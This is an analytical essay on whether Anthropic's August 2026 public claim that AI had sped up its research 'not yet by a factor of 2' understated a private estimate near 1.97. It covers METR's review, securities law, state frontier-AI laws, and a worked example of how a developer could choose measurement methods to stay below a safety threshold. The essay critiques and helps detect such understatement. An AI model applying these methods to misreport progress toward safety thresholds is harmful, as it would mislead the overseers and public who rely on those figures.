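In August 2026, Anthropic told the public how much AI was speeding up its research, which required it to settle questions of definition, measurement and credit together. It described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and argued in November that calling the speedup roughly two would have been more informative.

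### The public statement

Anthropic published the statement on August 14 in its second risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, since its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's report covered events up to July 15, so "not yet" described the position 30 days before publication. If the acceleration factor was rising by 0.05 a month, a figure of 1.97 in mid-July would have reached 2.02 by publication.

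Anthropic was more specific about the other way to meet its threshold, which is to have models that could replace its whole research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on the substitution test, CoBench, which asks a model to diagnose the causes of past problems inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's mark for a model that could replace the staff is 85 percent, so readers could see how far Model 2 was from it. For the pace of research, the headline statement gave only an upper limit.

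Commentators interpreted that limit differently. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's research was "not yet twice as fast", while Mowshowitz took the company to mean "just not quite 2x yet". Mowshowitz was closer to the private estimate, but had trouble reconciling any large speedup with the company's index graph, because Opus models were still on the old trend line and Anthropic did not credit AI with the jump to Mythos. However, the index slopes Anthropic had published in April were all at least 1.86 times the old slope. A careful outsider could have defended a speedup estimate of either 1.3 or 1.9.

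The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the report, but METR had started work at Anthropic's invitation two days before publication.

### The private version and METR's review

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two and was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

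That is 1.5 percent short of a doubling. An error of that size in either the recent pace or the baseline could have changed whether the indicator reached two, and nobody can measure a company's research pace that precisely. METR concluded only that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed its threshold by July 15, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

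METR could hold both views because the threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises. Anthropic's August report called a doubling a "potential early warning". The company most fears a feedback loop in which AI-driven research increases effective compute by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. Its policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in a year would be about 3.1 times the ordinary pace (log 1,000 divided by log 9), and a gain of 10¹⁰ would be about 10.5 times.

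The lower end of that range is closer if progress in an ordinary year is faster. Under the 35-fold yearly average that Anthropic used in its 2025 policy, a thousandfold gain in a year is roughly double the usual pace, so the early warning and the start of the danger would almost coincide. METR's agreement about July is also not a forecast. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

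In May, METR had objected to the evidence in the February report. Its objection in November was narrower. This time Anthropic had the relevant estimate, but METR thought the public wording conveyed too little of it.

### The figures that followed

| Date in 2026 | Document | Figure or wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report, on the position at July 15 | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
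| August | Private version of that report | Just below 2, plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| First week of November | Prospectus for the share offering | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | 1.97 from one indicator |
| November 5 | METR's broader assessment, on October | About 2, with an index estimate of 1.9 |
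| November 10 | Amended prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected models |

Mowshowitz cites the two system cards. Anthropic had privately put the speedup just below two in July, but the public figure rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in six weeks. At least part of that apparent rise must therefore reflect differences in method and in what the company chose to publish. Someone who saw only the public figures might have concluded that research had taken off in the autumn. Both "at least 1.5" and "not yet 2" are true of 1.97. Together they would have given readers a range of 1.5 to 2, but they appeared six weeks apart in different documents.

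The day after METR published, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason by October, but had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. The claim about AI's role is fairly easy to accept, because the policy requires only that the claim be plausible.

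The claim about pace is more open to dispute. METR's baseline was an average, but Anthropic's policy also requires double the fastest extended rate. If that rate was 10 percent above METR's average, a pace twice the average would be only about 1.8 times the fastest rate. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes a faster earlier stretch more likely.

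Cotra was also writing about October, and Anthropic's August statement was about July, so both could be right. The amended prospectus made it largely moot whether Anthropic had met its threshold, but it raised a question about the August wording. METR's index estimate for October was no higher than the 1.97 it had derived for July, so the measured pace alone can't explain why Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met". Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models, and the policy in force in August already had a clause allowing this. If Anthropic privately expected further acceleration at that time, an estimate just below two would have been a strong reason to use the clause. Its forecasts from August are not public.

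### Rounding, caution or selective wording

The simplest defence of Anthropic's sentence is that a threshold calls for a yes or a no, and a company whose best estimate is 1.97 can say it has not reached 2. This defence depends on readers taking "not yet" as a best estimate. Many would take it as a finding, since companies seldom say they have not reached a level when they think there is a good chance they have. Ordinary rounding would also have favoured METR's wording, because 1.97 rounds to 2.0.

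Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings in November. As the company's responsible scaling officer, he is one of the two people who decide whether it has met the threshold. In a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". This supports the idea that Anthropic was uncertain. But if the size of the speedup is hard to pin down, "not yet by a factor of 2" was more definite than the evidence allowed.

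Anthropic has a better defence in its belief that the estimate was probably too high. It recorded this belief in the private version before anyone had challenged the public one, so it can't be an excuse made up afterwards. How well it justifies the sentence depends on how much too high the company thought the estimate was. Suppose the estimate had a standard error of about 16 percent, roughly the spread in METR's later index estimate:

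| Best estimate after Anthropic's correction | Chance that the true factor was above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.97 (no correction) | 46% |
| 1.9 | 37% |
| 1.8 | 25% |
| 1.6 | 8% |

A corrected estimate of 1.8 would be consistent with everything in the private version. The central figure would probably be too high, and a one-in-four chance of having passed two is certainly plausible. However, the public sentence would then have had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and it did not warn the reader of this. To be 90 percent sure of "not yet", Anthropic would have needed to correct its estimate to about 1.63. The real uncertainty was probably larger than 16 percent, since METR's interval covers only errors in the models' scores, and this would require a larger correction.

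Attributing only part of the speedup to AI could produce a correction of that size. Anthropic's public statement was about how much AI had sped up research, while an indicator of 1.97 may measure the speedup from all causes. If AI accounted for half of the gain, the company would have been moving at 1.49 times its old pace without AI, and AI would have multiplied that by only 1.33. With the 80 percent share that METR estimated for October, AI's multiple would be 1.65. Either way, the statement would be comfortably true. But this defence fails if Anthropic's private estimate of just below two already excluded the other causes.

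People who suspect selective wording can point out that Anthropic included the qualification in one version of the report and left it out of the other. Confidentiality is a weak explanation for the omission. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but a competitor would learn no technique from reading that Anthropic might have passed a factor of two, and Anthropic published a numerical lower bound six weeks later. The omission also made the company look further from its threshold than it believed it was.

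None of this shows that the threshold was the reason for the omission. Anthropic had little to gain by staying below it, because crossing it does not stop any work. Crossing it would have created few firm obligations, and Anthropic met one of them anyway by showing an external reviewer the full report. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report* predicted that if a model technically crossed a developer's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic's revision of this threshold on July 8 fits that prediction, but its decision in November to declare the threshold met does not.

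On the evidence so far, caution is the best explanation for why Anthropic concluded "not yet", but it doesn't explain why a 186-page public report didn't include one more sentence about the uncertainty. By METR's standard the August statement was an understatement, though a small one measured by the gap between 1.97 and "roughly two". It mattered more to readers estimating how soon the threshold would be reached. If the factor rises by 0.05 a month, a company at 1.3 is fourteen months from a factor of two, while a company at 1.97 is less than three weeks from it.

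### What would separate the explanations

The most useful missing fact is whether the private central estimate measured the total pace or AI's contribution. METR has read the private version and could presumably say which, if Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic's reasons for thinking the estimate too high would be almost as useful. A known flaw in one test might justify a correction from 1.97 to 1.6, but a general feeling that such numbers run high would not.

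Drafts of the public sentence could show intent. They might show that someone proposed "close to two" and a colleague cut it because the threshold was near, or that an editor shortened a long paragraph without thinking about the threshold. Outsiders can't get these drafts just by asking. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that legislators should want to see METR's full report and learn whatever else the company knows.

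A comparison of the two versions across all their sections would be less intrusive. If Anthropic also left out qualifications that would have made it look safer, its editors were probably simplifying. If it consistently left out qualifications that pointed to higher risk or faster progress, that explanation would be much harder to believe. An outside reviewer could count the omissions of each kind and publish the totals without revealing any of the text.

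It would also help to know what Anthropic would have written if its estimate had been 2.03 and it had the same doubts that this was too high. If it applied caution evenly, it would have said that it had probably reached a doubling but was unsure. If it would still have written "not yet", its rule was to deny a doubling until the evidence was overwhelming, and readers needed to know that rule to interpret the sentence.

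### Anthropic's openness as evidence

A company trying to hide its acceleration would probably not have said what Anthropic said in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. It also warned, as Tom's Hardware reported, that the trend could lead to models that design their own successors with little human input. In September, according to Brinsa, chief executive Dario Amodei said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down.

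These warnings are evidence against a general policy of playing down acceleration, but they are much weaker evidence about how Anthropic reported a single figure near a threshold. An executive can sincerely warn the public that AI research is speeding up dangerously while a colleague words the company's own estimate as conservatively as possible. A warning about the whole industry also doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, whereas reporting a doubling would have made its own policy apply.

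Anthropic's treatment of METR is stronger evidence. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The data included the dates when most employees got access to models, which put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, but it let the private sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two appear.

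METR was also unlikely to have set out to find a doubling. Mowshowitz was surprised that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Any bias the evaluators had was probably towards a lower figure, which makes their preference for "roughly two" more persuasive.

But they could not show readers most of what persuaded them. McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying rivals could use the withheld details to speed up their own research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but Brinsa quotes its admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic allowed a comparison between its public and private wording, but outsiders still could not tell which wording the underlying data supported.

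The terms of publication mattered as much as the access. METR derived the 1.97 from the private report, so a reviewer with that document and no interviews could have done the same calculation. Other METR staff had almost exactly that access for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a different part of the August report using only the internal version. Their older agreement let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything, but if a reviewer on those terms had found the 1.97, the public would have learned of it only with the company's consent.

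METR had worked under a different arrangement in September, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied a questionnaire and an interview with its own AI research intelligence team alongside the benchmark scores, and it could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the text. For the November review, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. The November terms were a considerable improvement, and Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

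### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

No similar dispute has arisen over the other two companies, largely because they have disclosed little that outsiders could dispute. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its critical capability levels for both the automation and the acceleration of AI research as "CCL not reached". Google DeepMind has never defined how much acceleration counts as substantial, so the entry would be the same whether its research was running at 1.1 or 1.9 times the historical pace. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30 percent.

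OpenAI's count of agent-days does not measure the rate of progress, and a pace of 1.97 would be far below its fivefold Critical threshold. METR could make its comparison because Anthropic had set a threshold at two, published a statement about it and then shown outsiders the private estimate. The gap between public and private wording could be wider at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or there could be none, but nobody outside those companies can check.

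## When a true but selective figure becomes misleading

Outsiders who can compare a company's public and private figures still have to decide whether the public one was misleading. Philosophers and courts have both developed tests for this. American law generally treats a true statement that omits a crucial qualification more harshly than silence, which gives a developer with an awkward figure a reason to publish no figure at all.

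### Four ways to leave a wrong impression

Suppose a developer's best estimate of its acceleration factor is 1.97, and its analysts think the true value could easily be above two. It could give outsiders the wrong idea in several ways:

| Kind of failure | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| False statement | "Our best estimate is 1.5." |
| Half-truth | "Our measured pace is less than twice the old one." |
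| Pure omission | Nothing about its pace |
| Opinion without adequate basis | "We believe we are far from a doubling," from an executive who never asked the analysts |

A half-truth is true as worded but misleads through what it leaves out, whereas a false statement is untrue as worded. In a pure omission, the developer says nothing on the subject, so the missing fact does not make any statement misleading. An opinion without adequate basis can be sincere and even correct, but the speaker has not done the work that readers would assume. Such an opinion is often a half-truth as well, because it leaves out that nobody checked.

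Measurement discretion mostly produces half-truths. Each defensible method gives a true number, and readers usually see only one of them.

### What "less than two" conveys

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough information for the purpose at hand and having adequate evidence for each claim. Grice used the term "implicatures" for the further conclusions that a speaker invites in this way. In one of his examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. Both claims may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy.

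A developer that knew its pace was below 1.5 could have said so and told readers more. By Grice's reasoning, a reader might therefore take "less than two" as a hint that the figure is close to two, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's August sentence. But if the developer's own policy sets a threshold of two, that could also explain why it chose the number. It would say "less than two" at both 1.2 and 1.97 because both are below the threshold, so readers learn almost nothing about how far below two the pace is.

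A developer that says its research acceleration factor is "less than two" implies that it can rule out a doubling, but a best estimate of 1.97 can leave a 46 percent chance that the true factor is above two. Someone who thinks a coin very slightly favours tails would not say that the next toss won't be heads. The developer can avoid implying such confidence by adding "though only just, and we may be wrong".

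In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul rejects the general rule that misleading someone is less bad than lying, which many people accept because the listener draws the false conclusion. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks her dinner with peanut oil and tells her, truthfully, that he put no peanuts in it. An outright lie would hardly have been worse. On this view, a developer that set out to deceive would be no less blameworthy for finding words its lawyers could defend. The example does not settle how to judge a company that never noticed what its sentence implied. Frieda could also have asked about the oil, whereas people who read a risk report seldom get to ask a follow-up question.

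### What investors can expect from an opinion

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes its prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains an "untrue statement of a material fact". They can also sue if it leaves out a material fact that the law requires, or one "necessary to make the statements therein not misleading". They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

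In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact because it proves wrong. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing-home residents, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. Suppose a chief executive says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, but a rival released a sharper one last month. Her statement is false, but it would have been true if she had said "I believe" they do and had believed it. A statement of opinion is false only if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the sentence also asserts a false fact, such as a patent that does not exist.

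Even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission. Investors expect that an opinion in a formal filing rests on a meaningful inquiry and "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". A company that calls its conduct lawful may mislead them if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised otherwise. The company does not have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

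A developer with one of seven indicators above two is in much the same position as that company with one dissenter. A developer has much less excuse for leaving out the doubt when its central estimate is 1.97, because the doubt then comes from its main evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court added that readers infer more from an opinion when it is precise. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that someone counted them, while a statement that there is "enough supply" does not. Likewise, a developer that reports an acceleration of "1.4" implies that it measured more carefully than if it had reported "some acceleration".

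Justice Scalia objected that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. He thought an opinion implies only that the speaker considers its basis sufficient, and that the majority's test would invite lawsuits whenever a belief proved wrong. His objection has some force for speedup figures, because the majority told judges to consider the customs of the relevant industry, and AI developers have few shared customs for measuring acceleration. A court would struggle to say what inquiry a reader should have expected. But Scalia's rule would protect a developer that sincerely believed a very small test was good enough, and outsiders could not find out how small the test was.

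### Silence, half-truths and importance

Rule 10b-5 applies more widely, to statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and could therefore reach a risk report that investors read. But it prohibits fraud, so an innocent mistake does not violate it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how the rule applies to silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit of 0.5 percent sulphur in ships' fuel. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41 percent.

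An investor argued that other rules had required Macquarie to disclose the trend. The justices unanimously held that this was not enough: "Pure omissions are not actionable under Rule 10b–5(b)." The rule does cover half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out "critical qualifying information". SCOTUSblog quotes the opinion's comparison between a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert. A developer that publishes "less than two" but withholds the 1.97 is closer to the second child, who tells a half-truth.

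A company can face legal action for staying silent, because the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce its disclosure rules and Section 11 covers omitting facts that the law requires in a registration statement. But no rule discussed in either case specifically requires a company to publish its acceleration factor.

The missing fact must also be material, meaning "there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable [investor] would consider it important". In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Court weighed both the probability and the size of an uncertain event. A 46 percent chance of having passed a threshold that triggers new precautions would probably be material, while the difference between 1.30 and 1.35 probably would not.

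*Basic* is also the nearest parallel to an understated speedup. The company had denied that it was in merger talks, and the people who sued had lost money by selling their shares before this good news became public. Faster research is usually good news for an AI company's shareholders too, so the investors with a complaint would mostly be those who sold too early. Section 11 is a weak check on understatement because it protects only buyers, unless the true figure would have lowered the share price, for example by committing the company to a costly delay.

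### Advertising and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy that it later restated (FTC, 2016), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" reasonable consumers and would probably affect their decisions. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC judges the claim from that group's perspective. According to The IT Law Wiki, a claim may also be deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it.

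The FTC's test suits high figures better than low ones. A developer that tells customers its agents make coding eight times as fast needs evidence for that figure. A low acceleration factor in a risk report is harder to bring under the test, which concerns choices about products, because few people choose a chatbot based on how fast its developer's research is progressing.

### The state laws on frontier AI

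California's *SB 53* (2025) comes closer to the problem. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the safety policy the law requires it to publish.

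The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so sincerity alone does not protect a developer. Legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was under debate, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording, including the exception, in the bill that amended New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which began as SB 315.

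| Law | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois duties concerning frameworks and audits begin a year later. New York's original text, as National Law Review describes it, banned knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the law. The amended version drops the knowledge requirement, which broadens the ban, and the word "omissions", which narrows it.

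Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The laws are probably more useful for preserving evidence. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

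A speedup figure does not automatically fall under these bans. The laws define catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A developer that reports its research is 1.4 times as fast makes no claim about this risk unless it adds, for example, that the risk is therefore low.

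The definition of a frontier model narrows the ban further, since it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan says Anthropic used less than that to train most of the models it released in 2026, so the ban might not cover a misleading statement about the risk from one of those models.

The ban on misdescribing compliance fits better. If a developer's threshold is part of the framework it publishes under the law, then a developer that says "we have not reached our threshold" is describing how it has implemented that framework.

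### Four statements and what would cure them

Suppose a large developer, with a threshold at a doubling, makes the following statements in a risk report and repeats them in its prospectus.

| Choice | Published statement | What the developer also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of speedup | "AI has made our overall progress in capabilities about 1.4 times as fast." | AI has made algorithmic research 1.77 times as fast, and researchers get 2.83 times as much done |
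| Task suite | "Our models are improving 1.7 times as fast as in our baseline years, down from 1.8 in our last report." | The last report used another mix of tests, on which the factor is now 1.9 |
| Elicitation effort | "We believe our best model cannot reliably do research tasks that take a person more than two hours." | With the token budget its own researchers use, the limit is 14 hours |
| Attribution | "AI has not doubled our pace of progress." | The pace has doubled, and without AI it would be 1.2 times its old level |

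How a court would rule is partly guesswork, because judges developed most of the tests for share offerings and advertisements.

The statement about overall progress is probably lawful. It names the quantity, and the two larger numbers measure different things, so omitting them does not make the 1.4 misleading. But if the developer had written "AI has made our research about 1.4 times as fast", the statement's lawfulness would be in doubt, because many readers would take "research" to mean the work itself. Naming the quantity and the baseline removes that doubt. Stating the main assumptions behind the conversion would also help, since the 1.4 is an estimate.

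The statement about the test suite is probably misleading, even though both of its numbers are correct. The developer puts them side by side, which implies that its acceleration has eased, but on an unchanged set of tests the factor rose from 1.8 to 1.9. The developer may have had excellent reasons to change the mix of tests, but they do not justify the comparison. It could correct this by saying that the tests changed and also giving the new figure on the old mix. Publishing the 1.7 alone would have been less clearly misleading, but regular readers would still tend to assume that the method had stayed the same, and a sentence about the change would be enough to correct them.

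The statement about two-hour tasks is the hardest to defend. "We believe" does not help a developer whose own results contradict the belief, because under *Omnicare* the opinion has to fit what the company knows. If the executives who approved the sentence had seen the 14-hour result, they may not have held the opinion, which would make the statement false. If nobody had tried the larger budget, whether the sentence was misleading would depend on whether readers could expect a developer to test a model the way its staff use it. The developer could fix this by stating the token budget and whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.

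The statement about attribution may be misleading. It is literally true, because AI has multiplied the pace by only 1.67, but most readers would conclude that the pace had not doubled. They would not be misled if the next paragraph said that it had, and courts read a statement together with the text around it. The developer could publish both numbers: "Our pace has doubled, and we estimate that without AI it would be 1.2 times its old level." Separately, if the developer's policy counted any doubling to which AI had plausibly contributed a substantial part, it would misdescribe its own framework by using the 1.67 to deny that it had reached its threshold.

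By the same reasoning, Anthropic's August sentence was doubtful, and writing "just below two, and possibly above it" would have fixed it. California's exception might well protect the company anyway, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its estimate was too high.

### Whether liability would make companies publish less

Omnicare warned the justices that if investors could challenge the basis of an opinion, companies would stop giving opinions and investors would lose useful information. The concern is stronger for estimates of acceleration. A developer that honestly publishes a 95 percent range four times a year should expect the true value to fall outside it about once in five years. If it were liable for every miss, its lawyers would sensibly advise it not to publish a range.

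The majority in *Omnicare* answered that its rule does not punish companies for being wrong. An investor has to identify a specific fact about what the company knew or how it investigated, and show that leaving it out made the opinion misleading. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the basis of the opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Scalia thought "in my estimation" already made the tentativeness clear, and mocked the idea of writing "in my highly tentative estimation". But a developer can express its doubt in numbers, such as "1.97, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8", which is much more informative than another adverb.

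The justices also observed that sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about what they sell, which would counteract any urge to disclose less. This argument is less convincing for AI developers. They have reasons to advertise fast research to investors, but they can do so with counts of code or agent-days and leave out the acceleration factor.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* discussed whether the law's penalty would give developers another reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. One thought the penalty worthwhile as long as the law also made companies disclose enough detail. The law only partly does this for acceleration. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but it does not require them to set a numerical threshold or estimate their pace. Anthropic took on legal risk by naming a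 factor of two and reporting against it. Google DeepMind's threshold has no number, so an attorney general would find it much harder to show that the company had misstated whether it reached the threshold.

A milder ban would not remove this difference, because a company that gives no figure would still be safer than one that does. Requiring every large developer to publish an estimate, a range and the method behind them would remove most of it. The existing exception could then protect honest errors, and a developer that left out a known reason to doubt its figure would have little excuse.

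## How much room the choices give together, and how outsiders can detect its use

Even if a law required every large developer to publish an estimate with its range and method, each developer would still choose its own method. Developers make several choices for each figure, and those choices can all push the figure in the same direction.

### One invented company, 36 defensible figures

The following company is an illustration, with numbers of roughly the size that METR found at Anthropic. It has promised extra safeguards once AI has "doubled our pace of progress", and has never defined the phrase. Its index contains coding tests and tests of research judgement. Before AI contributed anything, its models gained 16 points a year on both kinds, or 18 a year during the fastest three generations. The company has since added staff and chips, and its analysts think it would now gain 20 points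 a year without AI. Over the past year, its models gained this much:

| Index points gained in a year | Coding tests | Judgement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, usual token budget | 30 | 22 |
| Public models, large token budget | 36 | 24 |
| All models, usual token budget | 34 | 24 |
| All models, large token budget | 42 | 26 |

"All models" includes models that only staff use, and the large budget is the one the company's researchers give their own agents. Older models could not use the extra tokens, so the budget doesn't affect the earlier rates.

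The company can weight the two kinds of test equally or let either kind make up three quarters of the index. It can use either set of models and either budget, and divide the gain by 16, 18 or 20. These choices give 36 combinations, with acceleration factors from 1.2 to 2.4 and a median of about 1.65. Four of the factors are 2 or higher.

A neutral analyst would probably weight the tests equally, include the internal models and use the researchers' own budget, because the promise concerns the company's own research. Dividing by the old average, the plainest reading of "our pace", then gives 34/16, or 2.1. But the company could publish 1.4 by testing its public models on the usual budget and comparing them with its fastest earlier stretch (26/18). It could defend these choices by pointing out that outsiders can check public models, that the usual budget follows common practice, and that using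 the fastest stretch guards against mistaking a lucky year for a trend.

### Choices that overlap

Starting from the neutral figure, each choice on its own has a modest effect:

| Single change | Acceleration factor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (34 points divided by 16) | 2.13 | – |
| Three quarters judgement tests | 1.88 | 12% |
| Public models only | 1.88 | 12% |
| Usual token budget | 1.81 | 15% |
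| Fastest earlier stretch as the baseline | 1.89 | 11% |
| Pace without AI as the baseline | 1.70 | 20% |

The lowest factor the company can reach is 1.2, although multiplying all five reductions together would give 1.0, or no acceleration. Most of the difference arises because the two baselines are alternatives, so the company can divide a gain by 18 or by 20 but not by both. The rest comes from overlap between the choice of tests and the choice of token budget. Extra tokens help mainly with coding, so using few coding tests already removes most of the gain that a small budget would remove.

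The staff survey does not add another reduction either, because it is used here only as evidence for the baseline of 20 points a year. If the analysts discounted their colleagues' answers more heavily, they would credit AI with less and raise that baseline, so the baseline already reflects the discount.

Earlier reports limit the company further. Suppose last year's report stated that it covered all models, weighted the tests equally and used the old average, but did not mention a token budget. The company could now change only the budget without anyone noticing. It could report either 2.1 or 1.8, which is still enough room to put the figure on either side of 2. The company therefore has by far the most room in its first report, and whatever method it uses there will later look like established practice.

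### How long an understatement delays the crossing

While the true factor is rising, an understatement can only postpone the date on which the reported figure reaches the threshold. Suppose the true factor grows by a fraction g each month and the developer always reports it too low by a fraction s. The reported figure reaches the threshold only when the true one has reached the threshold divided by (1 − s), so

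delay in months = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + g)

| Understatement (s) | Delay if the factor doubles in a year | Delay if it grows 2 percent a month | True factor when the report reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.3 months | 0.8 months | 2.03 |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 5.3 months | 2.2 |
| 15% | 2.8 months | 8.2 months | 2.4 |
| 30% | 6.2 months | 18.0 months | 2.9 |

The threshold does not appear in the formula, so the delay is the same for a doubling as for a fivefold speedup. Faster growth shortens the delay, but it does not change how far the true factor is past the threshold when the reported factor reaches it. If the true factor levels off at 2.1, a 10 percent understatement keeps the reported factor at or below 1.89, so the doubling is never reported.

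Reports also come at intervals, so an understatement delays the reported crossing by a full interval or not at all. With six months between reports, an understatement worth 1.8 months has about a 30 percent chance of pushing the crossing past the next report, which delays it by six months.

A company that uses accruals to overstate its profit one year starts the next with a correction, because accruals reverse. A developer that keeps using the same low method faces no correction, because the method lowers every figure by a similar proportion. But if the true factor grows, holding the reported figure steady requires the developer to understate by more and more. To keep reporting 1.95 while the true factor doubles from 2 to 4 within a year, it would have to understate by 2.5 percent at the start, 31 percent after six months and 51 percent at the end. The invented company can lower its neutral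 figure by at most 44 percent. At that rate of growth, its defensible choices would run out about ten months after the true factor reached 2, and it could stay below 2 any longer only by making a false statement.

### Looking for figures that bunch below the line

Accounting researchers can look for slanted figures without predicting what each firm's accruals should have been, a step the Jones model requires. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, sorted thousands of annual results into narrow bands and compared the number in each band with the average of its two neighbours. If nobody manages earnings, the counts should change smoothly from band to band. They found too few small losses and too many small profits, and estimated that 30 to 44 percent of firms heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

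Developers trying to stay below a threshold of 2 would leave the opposite pattern, with too many figures just under the line and too few just over it. But the test needs many reports. Suppose that a tenth of all honest figures would fall in each band between 1.9 and 2.2 (1.9 to 2.0, 2.0 to 2.1 and so on), and that developers lower 40 percent of those between 2.0 and 2.1 into the band below. The expected gap would reach the usual standard of statistical significance at about 110 reports, and even then the test would miss it about half the time. Three companies reporting quarterly would need about nine years to produce that many, assuming all three had set their thresholds at 2.

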